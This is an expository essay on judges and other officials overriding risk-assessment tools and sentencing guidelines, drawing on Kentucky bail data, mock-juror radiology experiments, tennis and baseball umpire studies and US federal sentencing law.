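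To find that an override was improper, and not just poor judgment, a reviewer needs evidence that a forbidden factor changed the decision. There is some such evidence about race in this city. In an earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) reported that low-skill judges made the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk wider than the tool would have. And when judges became stricter after hearing about someone else's violent crime, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. None of these defendants had anything to do with that crime, so it is hard to see a lawful reason for the difference. It would be bias even if the judges didn't notice it.

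The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges, and the low-skill ones were more likely to say that race mattered in deciding whether to set money bail. Their answers come closer than any misconduct rate to direct evidence of a forbidden reason, but they don't show whether race counted for or against a defendant.

Racial patterns in overrides are harder to interpret when officials may pursue several goals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which Black defendants received longer sentences when judges departed from a tool's advice. They think this may reflect bias. But a sentencing judge can lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a reviewer would have more explanations besides bias to rule out than in a bail case.

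A reviewer looking for political favoritism would want to know whether a judge's lenient overrides went disproportionately to people with ties to the judge's party. The judge's party alone is weak evidence of favoritism, and in this city it did not predict how well a judge did.

Overrides that favor one lawyer's clients could be more revealing. Suppose one judge keeps releasing a certain lawyer's clients against the tool's advice, while other judges treat them like anyone else's. A very good lawyer should persuade the other judges too, and unusually safe clients would be just as safe in front of any judge. Because cases are randomly assigned, the lawyer couldn't have picked a sympathetic judge. Judges in this city also usually decided before hearing from the defense, so good advocacy could hardly explain the pattern. The pattern still wouldn't prove bribery, but it would give an investigator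 a good reason to look at that judge's finances.

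## How recommendations shielded Kentucky judges from blame

Judges might follow a tool's advice because it tells them something about the defendant, or because it protects them from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. These motives are hard to tell apart because most courts adopt a tool's predictions and its recommendations at the same time. But Kentucky's bail judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk when the state added a recommendation about how to act on it in June 2011.

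Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 it used a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. For example, another pending case added seven points, and not having a verified local address added two. A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Within a day of an arrest, a pretrial officer employed by the court phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offense. The officer could also mention the risk level, but not the number of points. The judge then set bail within a few minutes, without hearing from the defendant.

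The legislature introduced House Bill 463 to address a large rise in the number of people behind bars. The bill recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. It did not change the scoring, but it required officers and judges to discuss the risk level on every call. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) stresses that the cut-off for recommending release was a policy choice. Judges had been releasing 32% of defendants without money bail, and the new recommendation covered 90%. To match the 32% rate, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

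### "Flight risk" was reason enough

A judge who wanted to set money bail against the recommendation had to give a reason. According to Albright, a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The tool had just rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low or moderate, so a reviewer could learn from this phrase that the judge disagreed, but not why. The defendant was not on the call to challenge it, and the court data that Albright analyzed don't show what judges and officers said to each other.

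Kentucky legislators were willing to make judges give a serious explanation for some decisions, but they did not require one for most overrides. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), people who could not pay bail earned a credit of $100 toward it for each day in jail. A judge could refuse this credit to someone who seemed likely to flee or be dangerous, but had to give the reasons in a written order. The section required no written reasons for setting money bail. For some drug charges, another part of the statutes required a written order when a judge refused release.

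### Why advice could matter to a judge who already knew the risk

Albright models a judge who cares only about reputation. If the judge releases someone without money bail and that person misses court or commits a crime, the public sees a mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can find out whether jail was necessary, though jailing people still has some downside for the judge. If the person pays, leaves jail and then commits a crime, the judge escapes blame because setting money bail now looks right.

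The judge therefore sets money bail when

*P*(misconduct) × *M* > *P*(detention) × *D*

where *M* is the cost to the judge of a visible mistake, *D* is the cost of detaining someone, and *P*(detention) is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible mistake brings the judge 10 units of blame, detaining someone brings 2, and money bail keeps half of defendants in jail. Money bail then brings an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of blame. Release brings 10 units times the chance of misconduct, so the judge releases only people whose chance is below 10%. Then the legislature recommends release, and the judge can tell a reporter so. If that cuts the blame for a mistake from 10 units to 4, the judge will release anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 25%, even though the judge's opinion of each defendant hasn't changed.

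Kentucky's recommendation added no information to the "low risk" or "moderate risk" label that judges already had, so it should have made no difference if recommendations only conveyed information. If recommendations reduce blame, judges should have become more lenient toward people at low and moderate risk but not toward people at high risk.

In this model, a recommendation to release protects judges who follow it from blame, but it doesn't deter judges from ignoring it because it makes detention no riskier for them. Advice to detain could deter judges from ignoring it, because a judge who releases someone against that advice is more open to blame if the release goes badly. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

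### How much the recommendation changed

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The same bill told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. Albright left those offenses out because this would have changed the mix of people who came before judges.

The study's broadest estimate uses a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after June 2011, so changes in their bail reflect what else was happening in the courts. Compared with them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, an increase of about 50% from the earlier rate of 31%. The increase began when the law took effect and appeared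 at every score from 0 to 13.

A narrower estimate uses defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 had a recommendation for release. Comparing the two directly would still mislead, because the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at that point, and people just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the jump in lenient decisions at the cut-off before and after June 2011 and took the difference, a method called *differences-in-discontinuities*.

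| Cut-off | Jump in lenient decisions before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk (release recommended only below the cut-off) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk (release recommended on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges were lenient toward 16% of people with a score of 14, so a difference of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

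Some of that increase may come from judges reacting to the risk level itself rather than to the recommendation, since officers did not have to mention the level before the law. The cut-off between low and moderate risk helps test this because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. The jump at that cut-off before the law was 80% as large as after it (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Albright infers that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases.

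In the remaining 20%, hearing "moderate" instead of "high" for the first time could explain part of the change. The effect of that label is at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), so it accounts for at most 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation alone therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions.

The 50% and 30–40% figures cover different groups of people, so one is not a share of the other. The 50% figure covers everyone at low or moderate risk and may include some effect of hearing the risk level for the first time, while the 30–40% figure covers only people near the cut-off and excludes that effect.

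The adjustment also depends heavily on the 80% figure, which is based on less than three months of decisions before the law. If judges had used the levels in only 60% of cases, the same arithmetic would put the lower limit at about 1.9 points instead of 4.6. Another of Albright's checks doesn't use this figure. It looks at people facing misdemeanor charges who scored zero because they had no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

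### Blame is an inference

Albright's results are strong evidence that the reform did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that it shielded them from blame, which the study did not measure. The most obvious alternative explanation is that judges were obeying the law, whose wording sounds much stronger than advice. The Kentucky Revised Statutes stated that a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant's release without money up front, and gave a similar instruction for moderate-risk defendants.

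The law still left judges a way out, because the court had to decide whether someone was low risk. The 2011 section did not mention the tool, although a later version in the Kentucky Revised Statutes tells courts to consider the pretrial risk assessment. A judge who called a defendant a flight risk could claim that the instruction to release didn't apply. But a judge who followed the recommendation could point to an act of the legislature, which is probably better protection than a score from a vendor or a court's research office. Albright cites judges in New York City who announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges were using a law as cover, and a purely advisory tool might not protect them as well.

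In a 2022 paper that Albright discusses, McLaughlin and Spiess offer a related theory in which a recommendation can directly change what a decision-maker prefers, as well as what they believe. For example, a judge might start to think of release as the normal choice and feel uncomfortable departing from it, even if nobody would ever find out. The difference matters for designing an advice record, because expecting someone to read the record should make judges follow the advice more closely if they fear blame, but not if their preferences have changed. Albright's data can't separate the two explanations, because the reform applied to the whole state at once.

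Some experiments test the idea more directly by asking people how much they blame an official. There is a parallel in immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the US government removed release recommendations from the tool it used, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

Shielding Kentucky judges from blame served a lawful policy, since legislators had decided that too many people were in jail. Judges and legislators may disagree about which mistakes are worse, and McLaughlin and Spiess's theory suggests that a recommendation can bring the judges' incentives closer to the legislators' aims.

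But a judge with a bad motive had the same protection. The recommendation favored release in 90% of cases, so a judge who took a bribe to release a moderate-risk defendant would have appeared to be following the advice.

### The effect faded

The law professor Megan Stevenson had studied the same reform over a longer period in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

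The number of people who got out of jail rose much less. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4. This is presumably in part because some of the people whom judges excused from money bail would have paid it.

The decline is hard to explain with the simplest version of the blame theory, because judges could still point to the legislature's instruction, so its protection should have lasted. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* summarizes Stevenson's result differently, saying that judges' use of the tool declined as bureaucratic support for it waned. Perhaps judges had followed the recommendations partly because court administrators cared about them, or perhaps a law protects judges less once the public has forgotten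 it. Kentucky also switched to a different tool in July 2013, just after Albright's data end, which makes the later years harder to compare with the earlier ones.

### Judges overrode the advice more often for Black defendants

The recommendation did not help everyone equally. In slides for a talk on the Kentucky study, Albright compares judges' actual decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the tool.

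| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money bail if judges had followed the tool | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| No money bail in practice, after June 2011 | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

These figures imply that judges overrode at least half of the release recommendations for white defendants and about 60% of those for Black defendants. Black defendants were also less likely to get lenient bail than white defendants with the same scores.

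*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, attributes Kentucky's disparities to the risk assessment tools. It cites a 2019 paper by Albright on the same subject, but Albright's figures suggest that the judges' overrides contributed more than the tool did. The comparison slightly favors the tool, because a rule that releases more than 90% of both groups can produce only a small gap between them.

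Part of the explanation is which judges people faced. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, a difference of about a quarter of the average effect. The pattern remained after Albright accounted for the judge's race, sex and experience, local elections, and the county's population and crime rate. The slides tentatively suggest that how much a recommendation protects a judge's reputation depends on who lives in the county.

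If that is right, some judges set money bail because they expected voters to be less forgiving of a Black defendant's release. Those overrides would be improper, because a judge may not jail someone to avoid criticism.

### What judges say about using scores

Interviews offer more direct evidence of the motive Albright had to infer. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban counties in 2022 and 2023. Judges in one county talked about a rule named after the local newspaper, which one defined as not wanting to appear in the paper tomorrow for a decision made today. Another judge, given the pseudonym "Judge Hall", described using the score as cover almost exactly as Albright's model predicts. When a victim wants someone locked up, Hall may tell the court that a risk assessment guides the decision. "If I'm being honest,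 sometimes we'll use it as a justification," Hall said.

Judges also relied on scores when they were short of time. One said a score was most useful when he had just run into court and had not read the file. Another found very high and very low scores helpful but learned little from those in the middle.

Judges set scores aside when they thought the tool had missed something or counted the wrong things. "Judge Garcia" ignored a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched Garcia interrupt a defense lawyer who was citing a low score and detain a man accused of using a gun with an extended magazine. The tool did not take the weapon into account. Both overrides had a stated reason that a reviewer could assess, unlike an override justified only by "flight risk."

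Many other explanations had less substance. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed in one of the counties opened with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges habitually said they were ruling "despite" it and added a perfunctory moral comment about the case. The same judge could therefore use the tool to justify one decision and dismiss it in the next.

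Esthappan argues that scores mostly help judges justify harsh decisions. Judges risk public criticism if they release someone despite an unfavorable score and that person commits a crime, but they face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests. Albright's model rests on the same assumption. Hall's example shows that judges can also use scores to defend lenient decisions. The interviews can't establish which use is more common because they record what judges said about themselves, not how the scores changed outcomes.

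A 2019 national survey cited by Esthappan found that 63% of judges always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the tools' recommendations. Some judges may therefore be following advice they don't really believe. In follow-up interviews for *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues heard from judges who valued the scores but doubted their accuracy and decided case by case how much to use them.

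Some judges don't see a score as protection. Esthappan recounts that in a courtroom the sociologist Angèle Christin studied, judges saw risk scores as a way of supervising them and eroding their professional skill, so they effectively ignored the scores.

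## How jurors, survey respondents and umpires react to a recorded disagreement

Albright inferred from Kentucky's data that judges expect less blame when they follow a recommendation. Researchers can more easily test whether outsiders blame people more for an override, because they can give every participant the same story and change only the advice. Other research looks at whether people decide differently when they know that a machine's verdict may appear beside their own, and some of the best studies are of sports umpires.

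### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

The clearest evidence that people penalize an override comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 ordinary Americans to act as jurors in a malpractice case. Half read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and half read about one who missed a cancer in a patient who later died. They then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

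Researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about an AI system that had checked the same scan as the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share of jurors who sided with the patient in each version.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
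| It also missed it, and it is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by almost 17 percentage points when the AI had caught the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, the share fell only from 56.3% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI's agreement protected the radiologist much more when jurors knew that the AI rarely missed anything. This is reasonable, because a bleed that a very good system also missed was presumably hard to see.

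Jurors who heard that half of the AI's alarms were false no longer held the disagreement against the radiologist in the brain case, though the information made much less difference in the cancer case. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right unless told otherwise. If so, an advice record that stores the recommendation without the tool's error rate will make an override look worse than it was.

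Blame also depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants and the same brain bleed, which the radiologist missed and the AI caught. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. Only 52.9% did when the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it, even though the radiologist had then missed the bleed twice. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses something.

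A judge who wrote down a provisional decision before seeing a risk score might get similar protection. That seems fair to an honest judge, but a bribed judge could easily write down the same decision before and after seeing the score.

### Rejecting the advice or departing from normal practice

In the radiology experiments, the AI was always right when it disagreed. An earlier set of experiments used advice that was harder to judge. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and harmed the patient. The AI recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one.

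Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated this with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the story, a doctor chose between a standard and an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

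| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Dose the patient got | Average rating, US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accept | Standard | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | Reject | Unusual | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | Accept | Unusual | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Reject | Standard | 5.03 |

Americans did not mind a doctor rejecting unusual advice. They were harshest on the doctor who rejected advice to follow normal practice, and so had support from neither the AI nor normal practice. They also thought the same unusual dose was more reasonable when the AI had recommended it (5.16 against 4.74), so the advice gave some protection to a doctor who departed from normal practice. The German doctors made that distinction more strongly than the American public, by about three-quarters of a point, so recorded advice may influence professional reviewers at least as much as it influences the public. The German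 public made no clear distinction. All of these averages are above the middle of the scale, so participants mostly thought even the least popular decision was defensible.

These results might help explain why hearing officers in Harris County were so comfortable overriding their tool in favor of the judges' bail schedule.

### Survey respondents blamed the judge either way

Researchers asked a similar question about judges, using three samples of American adults in 2021 and 2022, and got a different answer. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another crash and killed a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions, and in others had a recommendation of either probation or jail from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

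The researchers had registered a prediction that following the algorithm would reduce blame and ignoring it would increase blame. In the first two samples, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation was blamed slightly more than a judge who decided alone, by 9% of the length of the scale. A judge who ignored its advice to send the driver to jail was also blamed more than one who decided alone, by about 6%. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, and advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. Participants put some blame on the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. In the third sample, of 1,423 people, neither effect was large enough to rule out chance.

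Participants seem to have disliked a judge handing the decision to an algorithm. Many thought a judge who had followed the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgment, and this opinion statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Other differences between people can easily distort this kind of analysis, so the two-thirds figure is only suggestive.

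Participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. A judge in a county where people distrust experts might therefore lose nothing by ignoring a risk score.

*The algorithm let them do it* describes experiments with contrary results. Participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare that looked biased. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and a human adviser reduced responsibility by about the same amount. If both sets of results are right, recorded advice does little to reduce blame for a decision that ends in tragedy but reduces it somewhat for one that looks prejudiced, which would be the opposite of what anyone hoping to catch improper decisions would want.

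### Why a radiologist and a judge might fare differently

The AI in the radiology story spotted something that was already on the scan, so the patient's later injury shows that it was right and the radiologist was wrong. The algorithm in the drunk-driving story could only estimate what somebody might do. Many high-risk drivers never kill anyone, so a crash doesn't prove that the judge overlooked anything.

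People may also want different things from radiologists and judges. A radiologist's job is to get the right answer, but a criminal sentence depends partly on what the offender deserves. A risk score can't settle that, so people may think the judge should decide it personally.

Some of the difference may just come from how the researchers asked. Mock jurors had to answer yes or no, so a small change of opinion could flip a juror's answer, while the same change would barely move a rating on a ten-point scale. The studies differ in all of these ways at once, so it is hard to say which matters most.

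Neither group is much like the people who normally read advice records about officials. Jurors don't decide whether a bail ruling was negligent. An appeal court or an auditor would also look at cases that ended well, but every participant here read about one that ended badly. The drunk-driving experiments also didn't test how people react when a judge jails somebody needlessly.

Nobody in the stories had a bad motive, either. Mock jurors punished radiologists for honest mistakes, and they would presumably do the same to an official whose honest override went wrong. But an official who takes a bribe to release somebody won't be blamed for a bad outcome if that person behaves. So blame for bad outcomes discourages risky overrides much more than improper ones.

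The survey results do not refute Albright's explanation for what happened in Kentucky, because judges act on what they expect from newspapers and election opponents, who may be less forgiving than the average survey respondent. But if the surveys are right, a judge who relies on a score for protection could get less of it than expected.

### Tennis umpires and the mistake that causes a scene

From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge a line call and have it checked by a camera system called Hawk-Eye, with the result displayed to the crowd on a big screen. Umpires knew that Hawk-Eye might publicly show they were wrong a few seconds after a call. They weren't overriding advice, though, because they made the call before seeing Hawk-Eye's result.

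Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how letting players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye changed the umpires' first calls. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge, so the researchers compared 109 matches played without the challenge system and 589 played with it. The data did not include the original calls, so they inferred them from the challenge records and from who won each point. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the umpires must have called it in.

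Once players could challenge calls, umpires were more likely to call a ball in when it landed very close to the line. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The most likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, that normally settles the point. But an "out" call stops play, so if it was wrong, the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may well argue.

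Umpires also changed their later calls after Hawk-Eye corrected them. After it reversed an "out" call, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls "in" than after it upheld one. After it reversed an "in" call, they became more likely to call close balls "out", but the effect was smaller.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and among tournaments observed both with and without them, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been chance. The researchers also found no clear change in overall accuracy. The error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, but this could also have been chance. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the tennis research as showing that errors on close calls fell, but the November 2026 version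 of that research no longer supports this.

Whether the umpires' shift was an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2, while mistaken "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3. Challenges corrected only 34% of the mistaken "in" calls and 22% of the mistaken "out" calls. After corrections, the shift therefore left about 0.4 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.6 fewer mistaken "out" calls. If *w*(in) and *w*(out) are the harm that each does when nobody corrects it, and corrections cost nothing, the shift did good overall as long as

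1.6 × *w*(out) > 0.4 × *w*(in)

In other words, it helped unless a mistaken "in" call is more than four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call.

The same calculation would be much harder for bail. A judge who expects trouble only over bad releases has a reason to detain more people, as in Albright's model. But people disagree about how many needless detentions are as bad as one crime, and nobody can count them. Almog and colleagues make a similar contrast between tennis and bail, and add that their results are most likely to apply where the machine is nearly perfect, because people can reasonably argue with a less reliable one.

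Their paper also cites two of Almog's other experiments, which suggest that a record could discourage people from taking good advice. In one, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. An official who worries about looking like a rubber stamp might override a tool for the same reason. The drunk-driving surveys suggest that this worry would have some basis.

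### Baseball umpires, race and star players

When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. If it did, it is a strike, which helps the pitcher. Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) reported in *Strike Three* that umpires called fewer strikes when the pitcher's race or ethnicity differed from their own, but mainly when few people were checking their calls.

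Some ballparks had a camera system called QuesTec that monitored umpires' calls. According to SABR's *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, a pitcher of the umpire's own race got 0.63 percentage points more strikes in parks without QuesTec, or one extra strike in every 159 called pitches. In parks with QuesTec, he got 0.35 points fewer. Large crowds had a similar effect. SMU, one researcher's university, says umpires also showed no favoritism when a lot depended on the pitch.

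This finding has not held up well, though it would support advice records by showing that a forbidden preference disappears when somebody keeps a record. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* took account of monitoring and pitch location, got mixed results, and concluded that the evidence of bias depends on the method. *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB* notes that later research with more extensive data could not reproduce the finding. If there was no bias to begin with, the cameras cannot have removed it. The reversal in the QuesTec parks is also a little suspicious. Umpires may have overcompensated, but random variation in a very small effect could look the same.

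In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge ball and strike calls, with an automated system making the final decision. Lee and colleagues analyzed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges, 54% of which succeeded. Before 2026, umpires had generally given batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone than other batters, which made batting easier, and had tended to give star pitchers a larger one. This favoritism toward stars shrank in 2026, most clearly for batters.

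A player's fame should have no bearing on whether a pitch was a strike, so this is the closest the umpire research comes to showing a fall in improper decisions. But the league also changed its definition of the strike zone that year, and every umpire came under the new system at once. Lee and colleagues tried to adjust for the new definition by measuring every season against the same fixed zone, but they can't show that the challenges caused the change. Umpires also still called a larger zone when the pitcher was far behind in the count and a smaller one when the batter was. Studies of video review in soccer, cited by Lee and colleagues, similarly found that it reduced referees' bias toward the home team but didn't eliminate it.

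Individual corrections didn't seem to have a lasting effect. When the system overturned a call because the umpire's zone was too small, the umpire called a slightly larger zone on that side for the rest of the game. By the start of the umpire's next game, Lee and colleagues no longer detected an adjustment, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

The umpire studies probably overstate how much an advice record would affect a judge. Cameras can show that an umpire's call was wrong, but a judge can always claim to have noticed something that the tool left out. The results should carry over better to the parts of an official's job that have a checkable answer, such as whether a defendant really missed a court date that someone entered as missed in a risk assessment tool.

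## Written reasons and appeal in US sentencing and New Jersey bail

No instrument can show within seconds that a prison sentence is wrong, as a camera can with an umpire's call, so courts rely on a slower check in which a judge gives reasons and other judges may read them. The US federal sentencing guidelines are one of the longest trials of this approach. Since November 1987, federal judges have been given a calculated range of months at nearly every sentencing and have had to explain any sentence outside it. The guidelines are a printed manual with a table, much simpler than a modern AI model. Judges also had to follow them in most cases until 2005, so for the first 17 years the ranges were closer to rules than recommendations.

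### From a crime to a range of months

The manual gives each type of crime a base offense level. Facts such as the amount of money stolen add levels, and a guilty plea usually takes off two or three. A defendant's earlier sentences add points that determine which of six criminal history categories applies. A table gives a sentencing range for each combination of level and category. A probation officer does the calculation before the hearing, and the judge settles any disputes about it. In April 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, decided to delete more than two dozen adjustments that judges rarely or never applied, according to Davis Vanguard's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Adopts Amendments to Simplify Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026).

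The federal judge John Gleeson described a fairly ordinary example in *United States v. Pruitt* (2016). Kaylon Pruitt, who was 22 and had a burglary conviction, mistook a parole officer visiting his housemate for an intruder and went to the door with a shotgun. He pleaded guilty to having a gun as a convicted felon. The guidelines start such a case at level 20 if the earlier felony counts as a violent crime, and they take off 3 levels for a prompt guilty plea. That gives 17, which was Pruitt's total, although the opinion doesn't list the steps. His record put him in category IV, and the guideline range for that level and category is 37 to 46 months.

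The prosecutor called Pruitt dangerous and asked for the top of the range. The defense asked for no more than 36 months because of his hard childhood and mental illness. After saying that he had considered all the pertinent information, the judge adopted the probation officer's report and imposed 46 months without explaining why.

### What the law requires and what the form requires

18 U.S.C. 3553(c) requires federal judges to state their reasons for every sentence in open court. If the sentence is within a guideline range wider than 24 months, the judge must also explain why they chose that point in the range. If it is outside the range, the judge must give "the specific reason" aloud and also write it "with specificity" on a statement-of-reasons form. A judge who relied on confidential information can leave out the details but must say that they relied on it.

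The form requires much less of a judge who stays inside the range. If the range spans 24 months or less, as it did for 82.3% of defendants in the 2014 fiscal year, the judge ticks one box, and the form has no space there for a reason. A judge who goes outside the range must fill in another section, ticking the grounds that apply and explaining them. Pruitt's lawyer suggested 36 months, which was one month below the range and would have needed a written explanation, while the form required only a tick for a sentence ten months longer.

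Gleeson thought the form broke the law. The statute requires reasons for every sentence, and in *Rita v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court had said a sentencing judge may not presume a sentence is reasonable because it falls in the range. Gleeson suspected the form might explain why some judges gave no reasons, and wrote that it marked out "a path of least resistance". But his court upheld Pruitt's sentence, because Pruitt's lawyer had not objected at the hearing and the probation officer's report contained enough facts to support 46 months.

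Appeal courts have sometimes excused missing reasons, even for overrides. Clausen (2011) cites a federal appeal in which the court upheld a sentence outside the range although the judge had not discussed the required factors at the hearing or elsewhere in the record. In another appeal, the defendant's lawyer declined to insist on sending the case back just to have the written reasons added, which is understandable because a defendant gains very little from that.

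### How closely appeal courts looked

The guidelines originally allowed judges to go outside the range, or *depart*, only if a case had some feature that the Commission had not adequately considered. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court decided how much appeal courts should defer to judges who did this. Stacey Koon and Laurence Powell were police officers convicted over the beating of Rodney King in Los Angeles. Their range was 70 to 87 months, and the trial judge gave them 30. An appeal court considered his reasons afresh and rejected them all. The Supreme Court said the appeal court should have asked only whether the judge had abused his discretion. It then reviewed the reasons itself and accepted three as grounds for a shorter sentence, namely that King had provoked the officers, that they were at risk of abuse in prison and that they had been through two prosecutions.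 It rejected the arguments that they had lost their careers and were unlikely to reoffend.

Some members of Congress thought judges were using this freedom to be too lenient. The PROTECT Act of 2003, mainly a law about crimes against children, included an amendment by Representative Tom Feeney that required appeal courts to decide for themselves whether a departure was justified. The act also added the requirement that judges put their specific reason in writing, and sharply limited lenient departures for sexual offenses and crimes against children. If an appeal court sent a sentence back, the judge could not depart again on a ground missing from the original written reasons. This is much like the rule Smith proposes for bail.

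In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges, rather than juries, were finding facts that increased the permitted sentence. It made the guidelines advisory and told appeal courts to ask whether a sentence was reasonable. Judges could now also sentence outside the range based on the general aims of sentencing (a *variance*). In 2011 the court also struck down the rule that limited judges to their original written reasons.

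*Gall v. United States* (2007) restored much of the deference in *Koon*. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, then left the drug ring and rebuilt his life. His guideline range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him probation. An appeal court held that a sentence so far below the range needed an extraordinary reason. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that appeal courts must defer to the judge whether a sentence is inside or outside the range. But a large override still needs a stronger justification than a small one, and failing to explain a sentence adequately is a serious error. An appeal court may therefore find it easier to reverse a judge for giving no reasons than for giving weak ones.

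The Commission's yearly statistics show how often judges stayed inside the range as these rules changed.

| Fiscal year | How appeal courts examined an override | Sentences inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Courts disagreed until *Koon* in June | 70% |
| 2001 | With deference, under *Koon* | 64% |
| 2004, to late June | Afresh, under the PROTECT Act | 72% |
| 2006 | For reasonableness, after *Booker* | 62% |
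| 2010 | With deference, under *Gall* | 55% |

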